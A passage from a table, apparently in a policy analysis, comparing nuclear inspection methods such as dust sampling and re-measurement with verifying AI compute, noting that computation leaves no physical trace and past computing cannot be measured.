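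| Dust samples from surfaces | Nothing | Without an equivalent | Computation leaves no particles behind |
| Measuring the material again after a gap | Accelerators present, but not what they did during the gap | Without an equivalent for computation | Inspectors can recount hardware but cannot measure past computing |
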